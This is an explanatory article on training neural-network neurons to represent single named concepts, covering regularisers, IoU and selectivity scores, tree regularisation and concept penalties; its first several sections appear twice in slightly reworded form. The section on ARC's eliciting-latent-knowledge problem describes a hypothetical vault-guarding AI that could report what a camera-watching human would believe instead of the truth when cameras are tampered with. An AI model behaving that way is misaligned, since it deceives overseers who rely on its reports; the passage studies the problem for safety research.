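# Training neurons to recognise single concepts: interpretability as a regulariser

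## Neurons, concepts and regularisers

Interpretability as a regulariser means training a neural network so that each neuron responds to one thing that a person can name. A network that sorts photographs of animals would end up with one neuron that fires for dogs and another that fires for cats, instead of several that each fire for some mixture of the two. To achieve this, the designer adds a term to the quantity that training minimises, as engineers already do to guard against overfitting.

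### Neurons and layers

A neural network is a stack of layers. Numbers enter at the bottom, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones below it, and the top layer gives the answer. The layers in between are called hidden layers. A neuron is one unit of a hidden layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. When people say that a neuron fires, they mean that its activation is high.

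A neuron multiplies each activation from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that receives activations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 through weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, which gives a sum of 0.666. ReLU, a common activation function, keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so this neuron's activation is also 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer, with weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, has a sum of about −3.02 and an activation of 0. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the network's outputs.

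Most image networks are convolutional. In these networks, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the picture and computes a response at every position, so the output is a map, called a channel, instead of a single number. Researchers disagree about whether "neuron" should mean the whole channel or one position in it, but the first meaning is common in interpretability work and is the one used here. A dog neuron, in this sense, responds strongly wherever a dog appears in the picture, at the matching positions in its map.

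A layer with 256 neurons turns each image into 256 numbers, which define a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The concept "dog" could lie along any direction in that space, such as half of neuron 3 plus half of neuron 90. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains when the neuron axes deserve special attention. If a layer passes its numbers on only through linear steps, one can rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights. The network then computes the same thing with completely different axes. An activation function such as ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron's number separately. The neuron axes then form what the paper calls a privileged basis, which makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

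In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether the incentive has any effect. They trained AlexNet, an early image network, to recognise places, and counted how many different concepts matched some neuron among the 256 in its last convolutional layer. Then they rotated the space of activations at random and counted again. The rotated version had 80% fewer matched concepts, although it held the same information. The drop was smaller for smaller rotations. This contradicted the default assumption at the time, that random combinations of neurons are as easy to interpret as the neurons themselves. So something in ordinary training does line concepts up with neurons, at least partly, although the network's accuracy doesn't depend on whether we can see the alignment.

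*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) later found a similar result. Single neurons were more specialised towards particular classes than random directions were, but only slightly more important for overall accuracy. Because both tests compare neurons only with random directions, they don't show that neurons are the best directions one could find.

### What a regulariser does

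A network with enough neurons can usually fit its training data almost perfectly, and it can do so with many different settings of the weights. As Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, put the problem, almost all of these settings do worse on new data than on the training data. This is overfitting. A regulariser is any device that steers training towards the settings that hold up better, and the classic kind adds a penalty to the loss:

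$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

The task loss measures how wrong the network's answers are. For classification it is normally the cross-entropy, which for each image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right class. For a picture of a dog, the loss is about 0.22 if the network gave "dog" a probability of 0.8, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1. The penalty measures something else that the designer wants to keep small, and λ sets how much it counts relative to the task loss. When λ is zero the penalty has no effect, and when λ is very large, training reduces the penalty at the expense of the task. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends choosing λ by trial on validation data, which is kept out of training.

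Four standard regularisers come up again and again as the competition for concept-based ones.

**Weight decay** penalises the squared size of the weights. With **w** for all the weights together, the loss becomes

$$L_\lambda(\mathbf{w}) = L(\mathbf{w}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert^2$$

and each step of plain gradient descent with step size η shrinks every weight by a factor of (1 − ηλ) before applying the usual correction. Hence the name. (With more elaborate training algorithms, shrinking the weights and penalising their squares are no longer quite the same thing.) The effect is to spread the weight evenly over many inputs.

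**The L1 penalty**, Σ|wᵢ|, sums the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. It pulls small weights towards zero as strongly as large ones, whereas the pull of weight decay weakens as a weight shrinks. Many weights end up at exactly zero, so the network relies on only a few inputs.

**Dropout** regularises without a penalty term, by switching off each hidden neuron with probability 0.5 on every training example, so no neuron can depend on any other being present. At test time all neurons are on, with their outgoing weights halved to compensate. Hinton and colleagues wanted to break up what they called co-adaptation, where a neuron is useful only alongside several specific others. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, the best published result for a plain network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Dropout with a cap on each neuron's incoming weights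 cut this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the input pixels cut it to about 110.

**Label smoothing** changes the target. Instead of demanding probability 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest, *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) mixes the true label with a uniform distribution over all K classes:

$$y_k^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

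With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the target for a dog picture is 0.91 for "dog" and 0.01 for each of the other nine, so raising the network's confidence in "dog" to 1 does not reduce the training loss.

A penalty can help even when the penalised quantity is not itself bad, and weight decay seems to be an example. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found that weight decay improved the test error of image networks that made many passes over their data, even though the networks still reached zero training error and so were not prevented from memorising. They also found runs that ended with the same weight size and the same training loss but different test errors. They argue that weight decay changes the path that training takes by making the noise in the updates last longer. I would not call this explanation settled, and part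 of it is an explicit conjecture.

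## Neurons, concepts and regularisers

Interpretability as a regulariser means training a neural network so that each neuron responds to one thing that a person can name. In a network that sorts photographs of animals, one neuron would fire for dogs and another for cats, instead of several neurons each firing for some mixture of the two. To do this, the designer adds a term to the quantity that training minimises, as engineers already do to limit overfitting.

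### Neurons and layers

A neural network is a stack of layers. Numbers enter at the bottom (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel), each layer computes new numbers from the ones below it, and the top layer gives the answer. The layers in between are called hidden layers. A neuron is one unit of a hidden layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. When people say a neuron fires, they mean its activation is high.

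*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that receives activations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the layer below, with weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The neuron multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results to get 0.666. The sum then passes through an activation function. A common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so this neuron's activation is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer, with the same inputs but weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, gets a sum of about −3.02, so its activation is 0. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the network's outputs.

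Many image networks are convolutional. In these networks, a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the picture and computes a response at every position. The output is a map of responses, called a channel, instead of a single number. Researchers disagree about whether "neuron" should mean the whole channel or one position in it, but the whole-channel meaning is common in interpretability work and is the meaning used here. A dog neuron is then a channel that responds strongly wherever a dog appears in the picture.

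A layer with 256 neurons turns each image into 256 numbers, which define a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The concept "dog" could lie along any direction in that space, such as half of neuron 3 plus half of neuron 90. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains when the neurons' axes deserve special attention. If a layer passes its numbers on only through linear steps, one can rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights. The network then computes exactly what it did before, with completely different axes. An activation function such as ReLU prevents this because it acts on each neuron's number separately. The layer then has what the paper calls a privileged basis, which makes concepts more likely to line up with single neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

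In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether concepts line up with individual neurons. They trained AlexNet, an early image network, to recognise places, then counted how many different concepts matched at least one of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer. Then they rotated the layer's space at random and counted again. The rotated version had 80% fewer matched concepts, although it held exactly the same information. Smaller rotations reduced the count less. So ordinary training lines some concepts up with neurons without being designed to. This contradicted the default assumption at the time, that random combinations of neurons are as easy to interpret as the neurons themselves.

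*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) later found a similar result. Single neurons were more specialised towards particular classes than random directions were, but only slightly more important for overall accuracy. Both tests compared neurons with random directions, so they don't show that neurons are the best directions one could find.

### What a regulariser does

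A network with enough neurons can usually fit its training data almost perfectly, and it can do so with many different settings of the weights. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, point out that almost all of these settings do worse on new data than on the training data. This is overfitting. A regulariser is a device that steers training towards settings that hold up better, and the classic kind adds a penalty to the loss:

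$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

The task loss measures how wrong the network's answers are. For classification it is normally the cross-entropy, which for each image is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right class. For an image of a dog, the loss is about 0.22 if the network gave "dog" a probability of 0.8, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1. The penalty measures another quantity that the designer wants to keep small, and λ sets its weight relative to the task loss. The penalty has no effect when λ is zero, while a very large λ makes training reduce the penalty at the expense of the task. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), people in practice choose λ using validation data, which are examples not used in training.

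The most widely used standard regulariser is probably weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights. With **w** for all the weights together, the loss becomes

$$L_\lambda(\mathbf{w}) = L(\mathbf{w}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert^2$$

and each step of plain gradient descent with step size η shrinks every weight by a factor of (1 − ηλ) on top of the usual correction. Hence the name. (With more elaborate training algorithms, shrinking the weights and penalising their squares are no longer quite the same thing.) The effect is to spread the weight evenly over many inputs.

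The L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the weights, Σ|wᵢ|, instead of their squares. It pulls small and large weights towards zero with equal strength, whereas weight decay pulls less strongly as a weight shrinks. Many weights therefore end up at or very near zero, and the network depends on only a few inputs.

Dropout regularises a network without a penalty term, by switching off each hidden neuron with probability 0.5 on every training example, so that no neuron can depend on any other being present. Hinton and colleagues intended this to prevent what they called co-adaptation, where a neuron is useful only when several specific others are present. At test time all the neurons are on, with their outgoing weights halved to compensate. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, the best published result for a plain network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Dropout,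 together with a cap on each neuron's incoming weights, reduced this to about 130, and dropping a fifth of the input pixels as well reduced it to about 110.

Label smoothing changes the target. Instead of demanding probability 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest, *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) mixes the true label with a uniform distribution over all K classes:

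$$y_k^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the target for a dog picture is 0.91 for "dog" and 0.01 for each of the other nine, so predicting "dog" with a probability of 1 does not minimise the loss.

Weight decay penalises large weights, but it seems to help for some reason other than large weights being harmful. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found that image networks making many passes over their data still reached zero training error with weight decay, so it did not stop them from memorising, yet their test error improved. They also found runs that ended with the same weight size and training loss but different test errors. Their explanation, part of which is explicitly a conjecture, is that weight decay changes the path that training takes by making the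 noise in the updates last longer. So when a concept penalty raises a network's accuracy, it doesn't follow that the concepts caused the improvement.

None of the four standard regularisers measures what a neuron responds to. Rotating a layer's axes doesn't change the sum of squared weights, so the weight decay penalty doesn't favour neurons over other directions. An interpretability regulariser takes the same place in the formula, but its penalty depends on what each neuron responds to. A concept regulariser uses concepts chosen in advance, while a purity regulariser requires only that each neuron respond to one kind of thing, without specifying which.

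### Concepts, and neurons that hold several

Informally, a concept is a property that people can name and label in the data, such as "dog", "fur" or "striped". This definition is too vague to compute with. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) defines a concept as a function c(x) that takes an image x and returns the probability, between 0 and 1, that the property is present. The function typically returns just 0 or 1 if human annotators supply the labels, but it can return any value in between if another model supplies them.

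This definition is broad enough to include compounds such as "flying bird" and "water or river", which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) explicitly allows. An atomic concept is one that the designer treats as indivisible and assigns its own neuron. This working definition reflects the designer's decision to give "dog" one neuron, even though a dog has parts such as a snout and a tail. It leaves open whether the network, or the world, divides things the same way.

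Elhage and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried to define a feature. If any function of the input counts, "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. But limiting features to properties that humans understand excludes anything useful that a network has discovered and we have not. They settled loosely on defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular.

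A neuron that responds to one concept is monosemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that fires for many different unrelated features. This definition depends on what counts as unrelated. Bau and colleagues show a neuron in GoogLeNet, another image network, that fires on horses and dogs, and another that fires on white ellipsoids and jets. They describe both as concept generalisations. The first could pass for a monosemantic detector of four-legged animals. The second is harder to defend as monosemantic unless "white and roughly egg-shaped" is a concept, which the definition by Yan and colleagues allows.

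Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons. In superposition, a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in activation space. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, when one concept is present, the others look slightly present too. This interference does little harm if each concept is rare, because two concepts then seldom appear at once.

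Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own direction. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

Superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, is easily confused with polysemantic neurons, which each represent several concepts. Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes, but neurons can look polysemantic without it. This can happen in a layer with as many concepts as neurons, all at right angles to each other, if the concepts lie along axes rotated away from the neurons. Superposition also doesn't require spreading each concept over many neurons.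 The same paper describes a hypothetical set of 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels, so the set represents 200 features, each in a single neuron. The distinction matters when training neurons to represent single concepts, because a rotated layer only needs to be rotated back, while a layer in superposition has too few neurons to give each concept its own.

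### Scoring a match

Calling a neuron a "dog neuron" requires a score for how well its activations match the presence of dogs. Bau and colleagues based their score on Broden, an image collection with labels for more than a thousand concepts. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

Their procedure first runs all the images through the network and finds the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It enlarges the neuron's map to the size of the picture and counts a pixel as lit if the activation there is above that level. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU, with the counts added up over the whole collection:

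$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels that are lit and show a dog}}{\text{pixels that are lit or show a dog}}$$

Suppose the neuron is active on 1,000 pixels, dogs occupy 1,200, and the two regions share 600 pixels. The union is 1,000 + 1,200 − 600 = 1,600 pixels, so the IoU is 600/1,600 = 0.375.

Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04, and if several concepts pass, they keep the one with the highest score. An IoU of 0.375 is more than nine times this threshold. With the same 1,000 lit pixels and 1,200 dog pixels, an overlap of 85 is enough, so a neuron can count as a dog detector even if over nine tenths of its lit area is off the dog. The threshold is this low partly because of the 0.5% rule. A neuron that lights 0.5% of the pixels can't cover a concept that fills 5% of them, so its IoU is at most 0.1 even if every lit pixel is on the concept. Bau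 and colleagues report that changing the IoU threshold changes how many neurons count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable.

Human raters also judged the automatic labels. Among neurons that other raters had found interpretable, they accepted the label for 71% in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet but only 37% in the first, where Broden's colours and textures were a poor fit. They accepted human-written labels more often, for 91% of these neurons in the last layer and 82% in the first.

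IoU penalises concepts that are too broad as well as those that are too narrow, whereas simpler scores can miss one or the other. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a "pets" neuron that fires on the dogs and the cat. One simple score is the share of the pictures activating the neuron that contain the concept. "Pet" scores 1, but so does "animal", which is too broad. Another is the share of the concept's pictures that activate the neuron. "Pet" scores 1 again, but so do "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. IoU gives 1 only to "pet", with 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat". They also put 18 scores through two tests of this kind, one with half of the correct labels deleted and one with as many false labels added, and IoU was among the five that reliably detected both changes.

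This measure can still misjudge how selective a neuron is. The 0.5% cutoff discards weaker activations, so a neuron that fires at full strength for dogs and half strength for cats may look like a pure dog neuron. Keeping only the top label hides a second concept even when that concept also scores high enough to count. A neuron that responds cleanly to a concept absent from Broden scores badly.

The score also depends on the choice of images. Yan and colleagues derive an error bound for IoU over whole images, which implies that estimating the score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740 images in which the neuron fires or the concept appears. Picking the best of 1,000 candidate concepts, with 95% confidence that all their scores are this accurate, raises the number to about 2,100. If the concept is rare and the neuron seldom fires, finding that many such images can require a very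 large collection.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) describes neurons without expensive pixel labels. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts that can rate how well any word fits any picture. The method rates a long list of words against a set of unlabelled pictures, records the neuron's activation on the same pictures, and gives the neuron the word whose ratings best match its activations. Using the 20,000 most common English words, Oikarinen and Weng judged the descriptions a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. CLIP's errors carry over into the labels, and because the method averages a neuron's activation map into one number per picture, it can't distinguish a neuron that fires on a dog from one that fires on its lead.

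The other score that matters needs no concept labels beyond the classes that the network already learns to tell apart. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed the class selectivity index from neuroscience. For each class, take the neuron's mean activation over all images of that class. Then

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

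where μmax is the mean for the neuron's favourite class and μrest is the mean response to all the other classes. The index runs from 0, for a neuron that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a neuron that responds to only one.

With ten classes, a pure dog neuron whose mean activation is 0.9 for dogs and 0 for everything else has μrest = 0 and scores 1.0. A neuron that averages 0.9 for both dogs and cats, and 0 for the other eight classes, has μrest = 0.9/9 = 0.1. It scores (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8, even though it cannot tell a dog from a cat. The problem gets worse with more classes. With 1,000 classes, the same neuron scores 0.998, because μrest averages its response to cats with 998 zeros.

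The index also errs in the opposite direction, giving low scores to some monosemantic neurons. Suppose five of a network's ten classes are furry animals, and a neuron that responds only to fur fires at 0.9 for those five and at zero for the other five. Then μrest is 0.4 and the index is about 0.38, although the neuron is monosemantic. The index is low because it measures selectivity only for classes, which are just one kind of concept. Morcos and colleagues caution that a neuron with a little information about every class would also score low, and they repeated their analysis with mutual information for that reason.

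The selectivity index varies smoothly with the network's weights, so Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, could add it directly to the training loss. IoU as Network Dissection computes it lacks this property because each pixel counts as either active or inactive. A small change in the weights usually leaves the score unchanged, which gives gradient descent no gradient to use.

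## The case for training neurons to match concepts

People who want to train neurons to match concepts mostly want to see what a network is doing, and treat better accuracy as a bonus. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A network with one known concept per neuron is easier to read, monitor and edit than an ordinary network.
2. Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce such a network.
3. An extra term in the loss can produce one.
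4. The extra term costs little accuracy, or even improves it.

Part of the claim about reading and editing is true by definition. If one neuron represents "dog" and nothing else in the network does, there is only one place to look for it. How much this helps in practice has to be tested, as do the other three claims.

### What a dog neuron is good for

Suppose a designer assigns the concept "dog" to neuron 17 of an image network. An engineer who wants to know when the network has detected a dog can read that neuron's value without first having to search for the right neuron. To stop the network from using dogs in its decisions, the engineer can set the value to zero. Switching a neuron off to see what the network loses is called ablation.

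Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) use the same example in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of over 300 works on interpreting the insides of networks. They write that if a neuron robustly and uniquely detects dogs, ablating it should make the network worse at classifying dogs. This test can show that the neuron affects the network's answers, whereas a high IoU shows only that it fires where dogs are. Uniqueness matters because a second dog neuron could make up for the loss of the first.

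Now suppose the network spreads "dog" evenly over 200 neurons, so that a dog of strength 1 raises each neuron's activation by 1/√200, or about 0.07. Suppose also that the rest of the picture makes each activation vary by about 0.5, independently of the others. The engineer can't tell from any single neuron whether a dog is present, but can multiply each activation by 0.07 and add up the results. A dog raises this total by 1, while the rest of the picture makes it vary by only about 0.5, so the engineer can detect the dog. To do this, the engineer must first work out the 200 multipliers from labelled pictures.

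Removing the concept is harder. Zeroing one of the 200 neurons removes only 0.5% of the dog signal, and zeroing all 200 removes whatever else those neurons represent. A better method is to subtract only the part of the activations that lies along the dog direction:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - (\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}$$

Here **a** is the list of activations and **d** is the list of 200 multipliers. The subtraction doesn't affect other concepts if their directions are perpendicular to **d**. If the direction for "cat" has a cosine of 0.3 with **d**, the subtraction also removes 0.3², or 9%, of the cat signal.

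An engineer can still monitor and edit a concept that is spread over many neurons, but has to estimate its direction **d**, and any error in the estimate carries over into the monitoring and editing. If the network has a neuron that responds only to dogs, **d** for the dog concept is that neuron's axis.

Räuker and colleagues warn that people are more likely to interpret a neuron wrongly or incompletely when it responds to several concepts, and that attackers can exploit such neurons to fool the network. For example, an engineer who has seen a neuron fire only on dogs may label it "dog" and find out much later that it also fires on something unrelated.

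### The diamond in the vault

Monitoring matters most when people can't check a system's answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, calls one version of this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The goal is to get a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer. In early 2022 ARC ran a contest for solutions, which drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000.

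*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes the contest's central hypothetical case, in which an AI operates traps and other controls to protect a diamond in a vault from robbers. The AI's developers want to use rewards to train it to tell the truth about whether a robber took the diamond. But the robber or the AI might tamper with the cameras that people use to check.

Suppose the developers reward the AI whenever its answer matches what they see on camera. The AI could earn the reward by reporting what it has worked out about the diamond, or by predicting what a person watching the video would believe. These two methods give the same answers as long as the cameras work, so both earn the same reward. Their answers differ when a robber puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens and steals the real one.

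Looking inside the AI might settle the matter, but ARC expected the hard cases to be those where the AI's basic concepts differ from ours. An AI that modelled the vault as billions of particles might have no part that corresponds to "diamond", and translating its predictions into human terms could be very difficult.

One proposal in the discussion around the contest was to prevent this mismatch by adding a term to the loss that rewards the AI for having a human-compatible ontology, meaning a stock of basic concepts that people share. In the proposal's deliberately cartoonish version, the AI scores higher the easier it is for people doing "digital neuroscience" to find interesting things inside it. An AI with neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would outscore one whose neurons matched no familiar concepts. Developers could then train the AI hard without its concepts drifting away from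 ours.

If this worked, a guard could ignore the video and read the diamond neuron. But the neuron would have to track the diamond itself rather than its appearance on camera. Labels that people make by watching the video can't separate the two, because they are wrong when the diamond is gone but still appears on camera.

### What ordinary training leaves undone

Ordinary training aligns some concepts with neurons, as the rotation test by Bau and colleagues found. Supporters of a concept penalty need only argue that this happens too inconsistently to rely on. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) go further and list the belief that networks learn human concepts by accident among their field's misconceptions, though they agree it would be fantastic if true.

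One of their reasons is that even when a neuron in a bird classifier appears to represent wings, removing it changes the network's predictions only slightly or not at all. Another is that people share concepts partly because they have to communicate about the world, and they use the same concepts for many different tasks. A network that only sorts photographs faces neither demand, so it can rely on shortcuts. This is a reason to doubt that networks will learn concepts without being trained to, but supporters can also take it as a reason to add the missing demand to the loss.

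Freiesleben and König also point to dropout, which penalises a network for relying on single neurons. Someone in the ELK discussion similarly suspected that dropout and weight decay (L2 regularisation) make networks much harder to interpret because they spread each concept across several neurons.

If one neuron carries "dog", dropout removes the concept on half of the training examples. If 200 neurons share the concept equally, about 100 of them stay on each time, and rarely fewer than 86 or more than 114. The network almost always keeps roughly half the signal, so dropout is much less likely to remove a concept that is spread across many neurons.

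The argument is weaker for weight decay, because extra copies of a neuron need incoming weights as well as outgoing ones. If 200 identical dog neurons already exist, the next layer can read them with 200 weights of 1/200 instead of one weight of 1, which cuts the sum of squares of the outgoing weights from 1 to 0.005. Including the incoming weights can cancel this saving. In the simplest case, with one input passing through ReLU neurons to one output, a single neuron with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1 has a sum of squares of 2. Splitting the same function equally among 200 neurons gives each of them two weights of about 0.07, and the total is again 2. So weight decay doesn't favour spreading here, although it might in larger networks. Experiments are needed to show whether dropout makes real networks less selective (see "Does it improve accuracy more than ordinary regularisers do?").

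### A penalty on being hard to follow

The idea of building readability into the loss appeared under the name transparency regularisation in 2019, before the ELK contest. It starts from the observation that any regulariser favours some networks over others. Engineers usually choose a regulariser to improve results on new data, but they could equally choose one to make the network easier to understand.

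To train a network to be understandable, researchers need to measure how understandable it is. One approach is to take a kind of algorithm that people can already follow and check how well it imitates the network. Mike Wu and colleagues did this in *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Their method, tree regularisation, penalises a network in proportion to the length of the tree needed to imitate it.

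The calculation first runs the network on the training examples and records its predictions. It then fits a decision tree to those predictions, not to the true answers. The penalty is the average number of questions that the tree asks before it reaches an answer:

$$\Omega(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{PathLength}(\text{tree}, x_n)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and xₙ is the nth of N training examples. If half the examples need one question and the other half need three, the penalty is 2.

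Like IoU, this penalty has no gradient for gradient descent to follow. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate the penalty from the first network's weights, since the estimate does have a gradient. They trained the two networks side by side and restarted the second whenever the first had changed too much for the estimates to stay accurate.

The resulting networks were competitive with the best existing methods and much more accurate than decision trees trained directly on the same tasks, but they took nearly twice as long to train. The tasks all involved time series. For image recognition, a tree would probably have to be very large to imitate a network well, even with the penalty, and a person couldn't follow a tree that large.

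The trees agreed with their networks on about 85 to 90% of test examples, so they are no guide to failures among the other 10 to 15%. Defenders of the approach can reply that the tree was never meant to replace the network or explain its every decision, and that the penalty is there to make the network itself easier to inspect, so that people can find the cause when something goes wrong. But this reply doesn't provide another way to find the cause of a failure when the tree and the network disagree.

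Supporters of transparency regularisation hoped that it would take little compute, that it would not need a model of human thinking, and that people could understand the penalty itself without relying on another black box. Tree regularisation at best avoids the need for a model of human thinking, since it adds training time and uses a second network to estimate the penalty. It also does not constrain individual neurons, so a network that a short tree imitates well could still have neurons that each respond to five unrelated things. It supports training dog neurons only indirectly, by showing that a penalty on being hard to understand can change what a network learns and leave its accuracy largely intact, at least on small problems.

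### How much accuracy it might cost

ARC thought its existing counterexamples covered the proposal for diamond and robber neurons. The most accurate way to predict the world might use concepts that people can't understand. Forcing the AI to use familiar ones would then make its predictions worse, and a developer who left out the extra term would have a better product.

A critic asked why this reply didn't also rule out every other solution, since they all steer the AI away from whatever is fastest and simplest. The answer depends on which part of the system is affected. In ARC's set-up, a large "predictor" models the vault and a smaller "reporter" answers questions about it. Training the reporter might cost 10% as much as training the predictor, so doubling that would bring it to only 20%. A concept penalty changes the predictor itself, and nobody could put a limit on the damage.

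This objection is about the worst case. ARC wanted a method that would work however the AI turned out to think, and it accepted that a concept penalty might do well in practice if the loss of accuracy was small and developers agreed to bear it. So the two sides could agree about diamond neurons while disagreeing about what a solution has to guarantee. (ARC's other doubt was that a badly chosen term would produce neurons that merely look interesting.)

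People who think that training neurons to match concepts need not reduce performance much sometimes cite the human brain, but it is suggestive evidence at most. The brain performs very well, yet crude electrical stimulation of certain areas can act as a reward, which would be surprising if the brain mixed concepts together as much as modern networks seem to. However, an area that responds to a crude signal is very different from a neuron that represents one concept.

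Räuker and colleagues collected mixed evidence from artificial networks. In one case, compressing a network left it with neurons that were easier to interpret and only marginally changed its performance. In another, researchers pruned many connections from networks, ran the dissection test, and found that single neurons were no easier to interpret. Neither experiment rewarded neurons for matching concepts, so the fourth claim in the argument needs separate evidence.

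### Interpreting the network after training

The main alternative is to train the network as usual and then work out what its parts do. Räuker and colleagues call such methods post hoc, and call methods that act during training intrinsic.

Post hoc methods have large practical advantages. They don't change a network's accuracy unless someone edits the network, and they work on networks that already exist, including those trained by others. Nobody has to decide in advance which concepts matter, so an investigator can find one that no designer would have listed. Comparing neurons with labelled images has helped researchers find undesirable biases in networks, and related methods have let them locate and edit a learned fact. An investigator can also generate images that activate a neuron as strongly as possible, which avoids depending on any one collection of pictures. Sparse autoencoders, which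 became popular after the survey appeared, don't require each neuron to match a single concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a layer's activations using a larger set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time.

Concept penalties share some of the weaknesses of post hoc methods. Räuker and colleagues note that comparing neurons with a dataset is limited by the dataset's variety and labels, but training neurons on labelled concepts depends on the labels just as much. They also note that the effect of disturbing one neuron can depend on which others the investigator disturbs at the same time. This also makes it harder to check that a dog neuron is the only one that detects dogs.

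The best argument for acting during training is that an interpretation can become too complicated to trust. ARC raised this worry about interpretability in general. If an explanation of what a network knows is very elaborate, it is hard to tell whether it describes structure in the network or structure introduced by the researchers' tools. A network built around known concepts would allow shorter explanations, which are easier to test and disprove.

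ARC's researchers were wary of changing how the predictor trains, because neurons that mix many concepts may perform better. At least one of them was much more interested in techniques for disentangling such neurons than in discouraging networks from forming them.

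## Rewarding neurons for concepts named in advance

The simplest concept regulariser treats each chosen neuron as a small classifier. The designer picks neuron 17 for "dog" and neuron 18 for "cat", collects images labelled for each concept, and adds a penalty when a neuron's activation doesn't match the label.

### A dog neuron and a cat neuron by hand

In an image network neuron 17 produces a map of responses, so the designer first averages the map into one number, z. A sigmoid function then converts z into an activation between 0 and 1, which one can treat as a probability that the picture shows a dog:

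$$a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Let c be 1 if the label says there is a dog and 0 if it says there is none. The penalty for neuron 17 is the cross-entropy between the two:

$$L_{\text{dog}} = -c\ln a - (1-c)\ln(1-a)$$

Neuron 18 gets the same penalty with the cat labels, and the total loss is the task loss plus λ(L_dog + L_cat).

Suppose the input is a photograph of a dog, and neuron 17 fires at 0.2 while neuron 18 fires at 0.3. The dog penalty is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The cat penalty is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. With λ = 0.1, together they add about 0.2 to the loss.

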